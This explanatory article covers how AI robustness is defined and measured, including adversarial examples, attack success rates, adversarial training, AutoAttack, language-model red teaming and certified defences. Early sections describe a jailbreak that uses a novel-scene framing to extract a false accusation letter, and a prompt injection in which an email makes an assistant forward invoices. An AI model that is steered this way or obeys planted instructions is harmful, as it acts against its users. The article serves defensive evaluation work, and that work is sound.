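# What robustness means to defenders of AI systems, and what it costs

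## What a robustness claim says

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct or acceptable outputs when its inputs differ from the ones its developers had in mind. The difference may be accidental, as when a lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, or someone may have altered the input to make the model fail. Researchers, vendors, standards bodies and lawmakers do not all use the word for the same property, so a security team learns very little from hearing only that a model is "robust".

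These models learn statistical patterns from examples during training, and their owners then run the finished model on new inputs. An attacker can interfere at either stage. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning. Most outsiders have no access to the training data, though, so they have to attack through the inputs to the finished model.

### Attacks on a finished model

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model give the wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions a well-known case in which changes to an image of a stop sign made a vision model classify it as a speed limit sign.

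In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a trained model an input designed to make it err. For example, an attacker might rewrite a malicious program until a malware detector labels it harmless, while making sure the program still does its damage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, lists spam filters and ad-blockers as further targets.

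A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to break its developer's rules. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse to write false accusations against real people. A user asks for a letter falsely accusing a colleague of theft, and the chatbot refuses. The user then asks for a scene in a novel in which a character writes the same letter, and the chatbot writes it.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants text in material that a language model will read, and the text causes the model to act against the user. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email might read a stranger's message containing an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address, and forward them.

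Jailbreaks and prompt injections also attack a trained model through its inputs, so they are evasion attacks in the broad sense. Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" only for attacks on models that predict or classify, and put attacks on text generators in a separate category.

### The attacker behind the number

Two defenders can report the same robustness percentage after facing very different attackers. A threat model describes the attacker the defender had in mind: what they want, what they know, what they may change and what resources they have.

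What counts as a failure depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker may accept any wrong label or need a particular one. A malware author wants malicious files to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite error, so a test that counts both errors measures something the defender may not care about. Motive also affects how much an attack matters in practice. Carlini and colleagues point out that the well-known road-sign attack may have limited impact because few people stand to make money from confusing a self-driving car.

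An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks a test of the worst case. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century and call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random noise for each input, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

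The perturbation set is the set of all altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. For images, researchers usually use a ball of radius ε around the original in some norm (a way of measuring distance). With the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, the attacker may raise or lower every colour value in the image by up to 8. For malware, the condition should be that the altered program still does what its author wants, even if it looks nothing like the original. For a chatbot, it is hard to draw any boundary because users can type whatever they like.

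An attacker's budget covers queries, attempts, computing time and money. (Researchers also use "perturbation budget" to mean ε.) The number of attempts is easy to overlook but matters a great deal. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that when p = 1%, the chance of success rises to about 60% over 90 attempts. Over 300 attempts it would be about 95%. A real attacker who learns from each refusal may not follow this formula, but a defender who reports a 1% success rate without the number of attempts still omits the most important information.

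Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because the defender can declare any successful input out of bounds, or an attacker can produce one so drastic that no system could cope with it. Attackers must also keep to the threat model to refute a claim. If a defender claims to withstand changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.5, an attack that relies on some other kind of change does not refute that claim, though it may still be a problem for whoever bought the product.

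### Steady performance and resistance to attack

NIST uses "robustness" for two properties. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The wording comes from a technical specification of the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. The chapter puts robustness under "valid and reliable", next to accuracy, and covers adversarial examples and data poisoning under "secure and resilient". The two categories overlap somewhat, since the chapter also says that resilience relates to robustness and includes adversarial use. NIST is now revising the framework.

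Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST two years later, use "robustness" to mean the ability of algorithms and systems to withstand security and privacy attacks. They say they adopt the concept from the Risk Management Framework, but the framework defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances and lists security separately, so it is hard to see the connection. The phrase "NIST's definition of robustness" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the document.

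A vision model can be robust to rain, fog and poor light and still fail on almost every image that a skilled attacker has prepared. Random testing is a poor guide to what an attacker will find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. They also argue that if a determined attacker cannot make a system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not make it fail either. This holds only for variation inside the perturbation set. If that set is a small ball around a clear image, fog on the camera lies well outside it.

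ISO's work on neural networks falls between the two meanings. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 repeats the view that robustness is part of reliability, but it describes the task as showing that a system keeps its performance under "locally varying conditions", and it points to formal methods as one way to show this. A set of local variations around an input is mathematically very close to the perturbation set that security researchers use. The difference is that security researchers assume an opponent picks the variation, rather than chance.

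### Where the EU AI Act puts adversarial examples

EU law separates robustness from cybersecurity by intent. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 covers robustness and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, meaning protection against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and it names adversarial examples and data poisoning. Article 15 therefore treats what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness as part of cybersecurity.

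*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reaches the same reading and traces how the split between the two terms arose. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines counted resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness", and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity when it drafted the Act. Recital 27, which is in the preamble and not strictly binding, still follows the older usage. The split is also hard to reconcile with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose definition of a cyber threat covers accidents as well as attacks.

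Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks fit better under cybersecurity than under robustness. That seems right as far as intent is concerned, but paragraph 5 refers to unauthorised third parties, and the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often its registered user.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a November note for businesses, stresses that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.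 However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The standards that would make "appropriate level" testable are late. The updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows that by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Even once the duties apply, a buyer cannot count on Article 15 for a robustness figure, because paragraph 3 requires suppliers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use but does not mention robustness.

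### Robust accuracy

The usual measure of resistance to attack for a classifier is robust accuracy. Write F for the model, x for an input, y for its correct label and S(x) for the perturbation set around x. For n test inputs,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x')=y_i \ \text{ for all } x'\in S(x_i)\big].$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. An input scores 1 only if the model labels every permitted version of it correctly, so one mislabeled version among billions makes the score 0. The unaltered input belongs to its own perturbation set, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model labels correctly. Carlini and colleagues express the same idea as a worst-case loss, which is the average over inputs of the greatest loss that any permitted change can cause.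 If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, that average equals one minus robust accuracy.

Nobody can compute the formula by checking each case. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with ε = 8 each can take up to 17 levels, which makes roughly 10^3780 versions of one picture. Defenders instead use attacks and proofs to bound robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound, because finding one bad version shows that the model isn't robust on that input. Proofs give a lower bound by showing that no bad version exists for certain inputs.

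Suppose a team tests a model on 1,000 inputs. The model labels 900 of them correctly when they are unaltered. An attack makes the model mislabel 350 of those 900. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs, proves that 400 of the 900 are safe.

| Test inputs | Number | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right when unaltered (clean accuracy) | 900 | 90% |
| Right when unaltered, flipped by the attack | 350 | 35% |
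| Right and not flipped (upper bound on robust accuracy) | 550 | 55% |
| Proved safe (lower bound on robust accuracy) | 400 | 40% |
| Neither flipped nor proved safe | 150 | 15% |

The model's true robust accuracy on these inputs lies between 40% and 55%. The gap comes from the 150 inputs on which the attack failed but the verifier found no proof. A better attack might lower the upper bound, and a better verifier might raise the lower one, without any change to the model. The team can also use the two lists to check its tools. If an input appears among both the 350 successful attacks and the 400 proofs, either the attack code or the verifier has a bug.

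The range holds only if the attack and the proofs concern the same model and the same perturbation set. If the attack used ε = 8 and the verifier used ε = 2, the 400 proofs don't cover changes of size 8, so robust accuracy at that size could be anywhere from 0% to 55%. The flips at size 8 don't show that changes of size 2 would have been enough, so robust accuracy at ε = 2 could be anywhere from 40% to the clean accuracy of 90%. If a report gave "55% under attack" and "40% certified" without the two radii, readers could mistake the figures for bounds on the same quantity, as in the worked example.

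If the team uses these percentages to estimate results on future inputs, rather than just to describe these 1,000, each also has a sampling error of roughly three percentage points either way, assuming future inputs resemble the test set.

### Attack success rate and its denominators

Many reports give an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. In the example, the attack flipped 350 inputs, which is 35% of all 1,000 inputs and 38.9% of the 900 that the model classified correctly before the attack. Both figures are in use because, as Carlini and colleagues note, papers differ on whether the original input must be one that the model classified correctly. A third figure, 45%, is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack, including the 100 it already had wrong.

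The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. If a weaker model gets only 600 of the 1,000 inputs right and the attack flips 300 of them, the attack success rate over all inputs is 30%, which looks better than the first model's 35%. But the rate over correctly classified inputs is 50%, and the weaker model's robust accuracy is at most 30%, compared with at most 55% for the first model. A buyer who compared success rates over all inputs would pick the worse model, which scores better only because it has fewer correct answers for the attack to flip.

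For language models, an attack's success rate may be a share of requests or of responses. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common practice in which a harmful request counts as a success for the attacker if any of up to K responses is judged harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines the rate as the share of evaluated responses that break the rules, to be compared with a baseline, the same share for unaltered prompts. Suppose a tester makes 50 requests ten times each and gets just one harmful response to each of 25 requests. The success rate is 50% by requests and 5% by responses.

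Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, 100 times each. In their main benchmark, the same unaltered requests had a success rate of 0% with every judge. After 100 tries, the rate was 50% when another language model was the judge and 100% when the judge was a simple check for refusal phrases. Some of the "successes" were incoherent or off topic. Attacks that translated requests into rarely used languages had a mean success rate of 96.0% with the refusal-phrase check, but 2.7% with the language-model judge. For one of the target models, 31 of the 50 final responses that the researchers reviewed had only translated the request back into English. These models are old and small, so the percentages don't describe current products. But success rates for current products also depend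 on the number of attempts and the choice of judge, because that dependence comes from how the measurement works.

An attack can be run with different settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a paper from May 2026, compares the best single setting with all tested settings together, across two families of attack and three target models. The success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower with the best single setting than when a success under any tested setting counted.

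Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparison of such rates to judging two medical treatments by comparing one group's two-year survival with the other's three-year survival. They argue that a comparison is sound only if the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and the test, including its judge, measures those quantities accurately. Many of the published comparisons they examined do not meet both conditions.

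### A complete claim

"The model is 55% robust" leaves out the model version, the threat model, the measure and the kind of evidence. Without the version, the figure may describe a system that nobody runs any more, since owners retrain models. For a language model, a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or sampling temperature (how much chance enters each answer) can be enough to change the result. Without the threat model, the 55% might refer to changes of size 8 or size 2, from an attacker with one try or a thousand. Without the measure, the reader cannot tell whether the figure is robust accuracy or one minus an attack success rate, which in the example would be 65% or 61.1% for the same test, depending on how that rate is defined. The kind of evidence determines whether the figure is an upper or lower bound, since an attack shows that robust accuracy is at most 55%,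 while a proof would show that it is at least 55%.

A claim with all four items is longer and much more useful. A claim about an image classifier might read: "Version 3.2 of the classifier has a robust accuracy of at most 55% (shown by attack) and at least 40% (shown by proof) on 1,000 test images, against an attacker with full knowledge who may change each colour value by up to 8." A claim about a chatbot might read: "In attack tests on the March release with its production settings, users without inside knowledge got ten attempts at each of 200 forbidden requests. Human reviewers judged that 12% of the requests succeeded at least once." Another team can repeat either test and perhaps refute the claim.

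People who agree on all of this still disagree about what evidence is enough to call a defence robust. Researchers who test defences by trying to break them, such as Carlini and colleagues, judge a defence by how it performs against the strongest attack anyone has found. Specialists in formal verification and certified defences want a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Security engineers who run models inside larger products tend to assume that some attack will get through, and care more about the resources an attacker needs and how much damage the rest of the system allows.

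## Robustness as resistance to the strongest attack found

One reason to judge a defence by the strongest attack found is Kerckhoffs' principle, which implies that a defence gets no credit for attacks that failed only because the attacker didn't know the design. Carlini and colleagues added a second reason in 2019, when they called adversarial robustness a "negative goal". A defender wants to show that no attack works, but nobody can try every attack. So after building the defence, the defender has to try as hard as possible to break it. The resulting robustness figure is the model's lowest accuracy under any attack tried so far.

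Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and David Wagner had used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against an attacker that weak. The 2019 guide says they regret not making this clear, and it discourages researchers from citing the earlier work to justify such tests.

### The worst change to a linear classifier

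One can work out the strongest attack on a linear classifier by hand. The model multiplies each feature of the input x by its weight in w, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. With the correct class written as y = +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right.

Suppose the attacker may change every feature by up to ε. The most damaging change moves every feature by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each feature then costs the model ε times the absolute value of its weight, which gives

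$$\text{worst margin} = y(w\cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose a model has weights (2, −1) and b = 0, and the correct class for the input (1, 1.5) is +1. The total, which is also the margin, is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first feature to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.6. The total falls to 0.2, and the model is still right. With ε = 0.2, the input becomes (0.8, 1.7), the total falls to −0.1, and the model is wrong. The total reaches zero when ε equals the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

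Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain how changes too small to notice can fool an image model. The total damage grows with the number of features, even though no feature moves by more than ε. Random noise does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and weights of equal size, the worst change does about 55 times as much damage as typical random changes of the same size. The paper's linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after the worst change with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

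For a linear model, a formula gives the worst permitted change to an input, and an input that survives that change survives every other permitted change. Neural networks have no such formula. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image models, that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. The known exact methods become too slow to use as networks grow, so attackers have to search for the worst change instead of calculating it.

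### Projected gradient descent

The search relies on the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each input value rose slightly, as the weights did for the score in the linear case. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This finds the strongest attack of that size on a linear classifier with two classes, but a network's gradient changes as the input changes, so one big step can miss the strongest attack.

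Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. With the usual limit of ε on each colour value, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
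3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε from its original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model gets the image wrong.

In symbols, with θ for the model's weights, L for the loss and Π for the projection onto the perturbation set,

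$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

(The method climbs the loss. The word "descent" comes from treating this as going down on the negative of the loss.)

A search like this could stop at one image while another in the set has a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many different images, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients would do much better. The results are good evidence that more restarts would not have helped on those networks. But they cover only attackers who follow gradients, and Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

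### Adversarial training

The same attack can be part of a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has done the worst to every example:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the defender's problem, the outer minimum. For each batch of training images, the program runs projected gradient descent on every image against the current network. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels. Because the program attacks the updated network each time, the network always trains on images that exploit its latest weaknesses. These attacks increase the amount of computation needed for training.

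If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no permitted attack would succeed. But the program computes only the highest loss reached in a few steps of projected gradient descent, which may be lower than the true inner maximum, so the guarantee is only as good as that search.

A network trained against a weak attack may resist only that attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network partly on images from their one-step attack, and its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on the one-step attack with a large ε, the networks resisted it but had no robustness against projected gradient descent, so a tester who used only the one-step attack would have wrongly called them robust.

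Mądry and colleagues then trained a network against the stronger attack, with seven steps and ε = 8. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network got 87.3% of unaltered test images right, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% after twenty. Its measured robustness fell by ten percentage points as the attack improved, though the network itself hadn't changed. Networks that were too small learned to give every image the same label when trained against the strong attack.

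### AutoAttack

If a tester chooses the settings for projected gradient descent badly, the network looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove that choice in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They identified the fixed step size and the usual loss function, cross-entropy, as two reasons the attack can fail. If a network is extremely confident in its answers, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant can restore the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions.

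Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard battery called AutoAttack. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

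The variety of attacks matters a great deal for some models. One CIFAR-10 model, by Pang and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 89.48% against the cross-entropy version of an attack and 0.00% against the other version. Its developers had reported 31.4%. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points. For the one exception, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

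Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the ultimate attack. If a model fails, the altered images that fooled it prove that it is less robust than claimed. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because AutoAttack's four attacks are fixed and a new defence may happen to disrupt all of them.

A defence called k-winners-take-all weakened several of the attacks in AutoAttack. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the input switch different parts of the network on and off and the gradient becomes a poor guide for an attack. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Run alone, the better of the two gradient-descent attacks lowered accuracy to 32.34%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. When Croce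 and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. After this case, they added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the result of the gradient-based attacks. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack for its ranking, also excludes models whose design is known to defeat standard attacks, such as those that add randomness to each answer.

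In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue that a better battery of attacks could not close the gap. They broke thirteen published defences, most of which had already faced attacks meant to be adaptive, and found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which in 2020 meant automation by a fixed program. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language-model agents can break image defences on their own. If agents come to do this reliably, the expert labour that Tramèr and colleagues thought indispensable would become much easier for both defenders and attackers to obtain.

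### Checks on an attack test

When an attack fails, either the defence is good or the tester made a mistake, and the result looks the same in both cases. Most of the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues is about telling the two apart.

The tester has to know the defence and attack all of it, including any step that cleans up the input before it reaches the model. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to release their code and trained model so that outsiders can attack the whole defence too.

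The attack also has to be adaptive, which means the tester should ask why the defence might stop a known attack and change the attack accordingly. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned them against other defences. If a defence rounds colour values before classifying an image, for example, tiny changes to the image rarely affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the real defence to get its output but compute the gradient as if the rounding step had left the image unchanged. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise. Tramèr and colleagues found that their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. A common flaw in the defenders' attacks was a loss function that did not track success, so even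 the image with the highest loss could be one that the model still classified correctly.

The tester should keep raising the attack's compute budget until the result stops changing. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If more attacks then succeed, the original number of steps was too small. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so the threat model should not set a low limit on steps.

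Increasing ε provides a different kind of check on an attack, because high accuracy is impossible when ε is large enough. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no model can beat random guessing. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Shaham's team had tested only with the one-step attack, and accuracy that high shows that the attack was failing.

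Other checks test whether a defence has hidden gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The table lists tests from the guide that a buyer can ask a supplier about.

| Test | Expected result | Likely problem if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of attack steps | Accuracy hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Increase ε | Accuracy keeps falling, down to guessing or below | The attack is faulty |
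| Compare many steps with a single step | Many steps do more damage | The many-step attack is faulty |
| Compare attacks with and without gradients | Attacks with gradients do more damage | The defence hides its gradients |
| Reuse adversarial examples made on a similar model | They do less damage than a direct attack | The defence hides its gradients |
| Switch the defence off and attack again | The attack succeeds easily | The attack is too weak to test anything |

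Testers should also count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right, one attack flips 300 of them and another flips 280, with 200 in common. Together the attacks flip 380 images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 52%, compared with the 60% measured using the stronger attack alone.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could still satisfy every item on their checklist. In it they describe mistakes that researchers had made by February 2019, and they expect later mistakes to be different.

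### Red teaming language models

For language models, testing by attack is usually called red teaming. People or programs try to get the system to do something its developer forbids, such as giving instructions for a crime or obeying a command hidden in an email. This produces a collection of failures and often an attack success rate. Much of the empirical approach also applies here, since good red teamers learn how the defences work, change their attacks when one fails and keep trying.

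In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe what does not carry over. The paper's full title includes the claim that this field "is not making any progress" on language models.

Researchers have not agreed on a perturbation set (the changes an attacker is allowed to make) for chatbots. With images, the right answer depends on the input. An attacker who replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog has achieved nothing, so researchers allow only small changes. A harmful answer from a chatbot is harmful whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural limit on which prompts to allow. Attackers use role play, long conversations, strings of gibberish and, if they have the model's weights, further training. Testers have to decide case by case what counts as a successful attack. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat harmful text the user has just typed, the output is harmful but the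 "attack" reveals nothing new.

Attacks on language models also lack a clear objective to optimize. A program attacking an image classifier can raise the loss on the correct label, but no formula measures how harmful a reply is. Researchers have used stand-ins, such as the probability that the reply begins with "Sure, I can help you with that", but a reply can begin that way and contain nothing useful. Text is also hard to search because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a tiny amount, so gradients are a poor guide to which changes will help. Rando and colleagues conclude that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, but they cite work from 2024, and automated attackers may have improved since.

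The tester often also needs another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues report that such judges are less reliable than human judgement and may themselves be open to attack. They also warn that if a defence filters outputs with a model much like the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence can get a near-perfect score while letting those answers through.

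A red-team figure therefore measures how often a particular group of testers, with a given budget, got one version of the system to produce something that one judge called a failure. For a fixed list of forbidden requests, the figure can still give an upper bound on robustness, as an attack on a classifier does. If testers got harmful answers to 30 of 200 requests, at most 170 are safe from attack. But the bound depends on the judge. If ten of the 30 answers were actually harmless, up to 180 requests might be safe. People can restore the bound by checking the 30 successes by hand, which is much less work than checking every response. Harmful answers that the judge missed matter less, because counting them would only lower the bound.

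Weak attacks can also make a defence look stronger than the evidence warrants. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a defence for language-model agents (models that can use software tools), reports an attack success rate of 0% under adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. On a third benchmark, an automated attack called AutoDojo did little better than the original attacks, so the paper rightly excludes it from the adaptive results as too weak to be informative. The 0% still applies only to the attacks and benchmarks used to measure it.

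### How much a failed attack can tell a defender

The best argument for the empirical approach is that it works on any model of any size. A tester only needs to run the system, so they can test the product customers use, including its filters and settings, without a mathematical description of how the parts fit together. Testing also finds actual failures that engineers can examine and fix. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs in principle, but when they wrote their guide, verification programs were too slow for even modest networks. They also observed that the best defences without proofs often seemed far more robust than those with proofs.

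Evidence also suggests that careful attack tests can come close to a model's true robust accuracy. For one model that reads handwritten digits, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 93.96%, and a verifier had proved a lower bound of 93.32%. No future attack of the stated kind can therefore lower the result by more than 0.64 percentage points on the same test images. The model's developers had trained it to be easy to verify, so the gap may be larger for other models. Results for adversarial training have also held up well. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, and AutoAttack lowered it only to 44.04%. On the public leaderboard for attacks on that network, the best two attacks differed by 0.03 points.

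When many runs of an attack reach similar results, a much better attack is less likely but still possible. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 starting points, but every run used a method chosen in advance. A different loss function or a search without gradients can find attacks that all those runs missed, as happened with other defences. Testing more images reduces only the sampling error. Nobody can calculate a similar margin of error for future attacks, because attackers will choose their methods after reading about the ones that failed.

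## Robustness as a mathematical proof

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. The defender fixes a perturbation set and proves that the model gives the same label to every input in it. An attacker who keeps to the threat model can only pick inputs from that set, so the attack cannot succeed. Researchers call this certified robustness, and they call the proof for a particular input a certificate.

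Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of an error that an attack test missed. They attacked a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using 200 steps of projected gradient descent and ten random restarts. For one image of an eight, with ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found an image that the network classified as a two.

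### The case for certificates

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certification can end the cycle in which defenders propose defenses and attackers break them. (ℓp stands for the family of norms that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model both labels correctly and can certify. Unlike accuracy under attack, it stays the same when someone publishes a better attack.

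Certified accuracy also gives a proven lower bound on accuracy under future attacks. If future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and an attacker alters each one by up to ε, the model's expected accuracy is at least its certified accuracy on unaltered inputs from that source. The proof assumes that a change of size ε never alters the correct label. A test set gives only an estimate of certified accuracy, so sampling error remains.

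A defender can also certify inputs while the system is in use, and reject the ones that fail or pass them to a person. This works even if the input was altered before it arrived. If the attacker moved the original by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered input. A certificate of radius ε around the altered input therefore covers the original too, and the model gives the label it would have given without the attack. When the check fails, the defender can't tell whether there was an attack. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make the system less useful by deliberately sending inputs that fail.

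A certified label can still be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified networks, points out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers can leave such cases out of the count on a test set because they know the correct labels, but they can't do this in live use.

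Critics object that real attackers need not stay inside a norm ball, the set of inputs within a small distance of the original. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to such small changes is a minimum requirement, because a change too small to see carries no meaning and a model that responds to it must be using the wrong features, like a model that recognises dogs by their tennis balls. Some larger changes fit the same mathematics. Rotating an image alters many colour values a great deal, but the angle is a single number that a defender can bound. No formula covers every image that a person would call "the same", and if a second model judged the similarity, an attacker could fool that model as well. These arguments explain well why researchers prove things about norm balls, but they give no reason to expect attackers to stay inside them.

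Mangal and colleagues also argue that certification need not reduce accuracy in principle. If inputs with different correct labels are always at least 2ε apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify. They concede that a network may need extra capacity to approximate such a function, and that training such a network is hard in practice. They acknowledged in 2023 that few organisations used certified defences.

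### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each value inside the network, wide enough to contain that value for every permitted input.

An example network has two inputs and two hidden values. ReLU, a function very common in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{margin}=h_1-h_2-0.7$$

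The network is right when the margin is positive. The input is (1, 0.5), and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Value at the input | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
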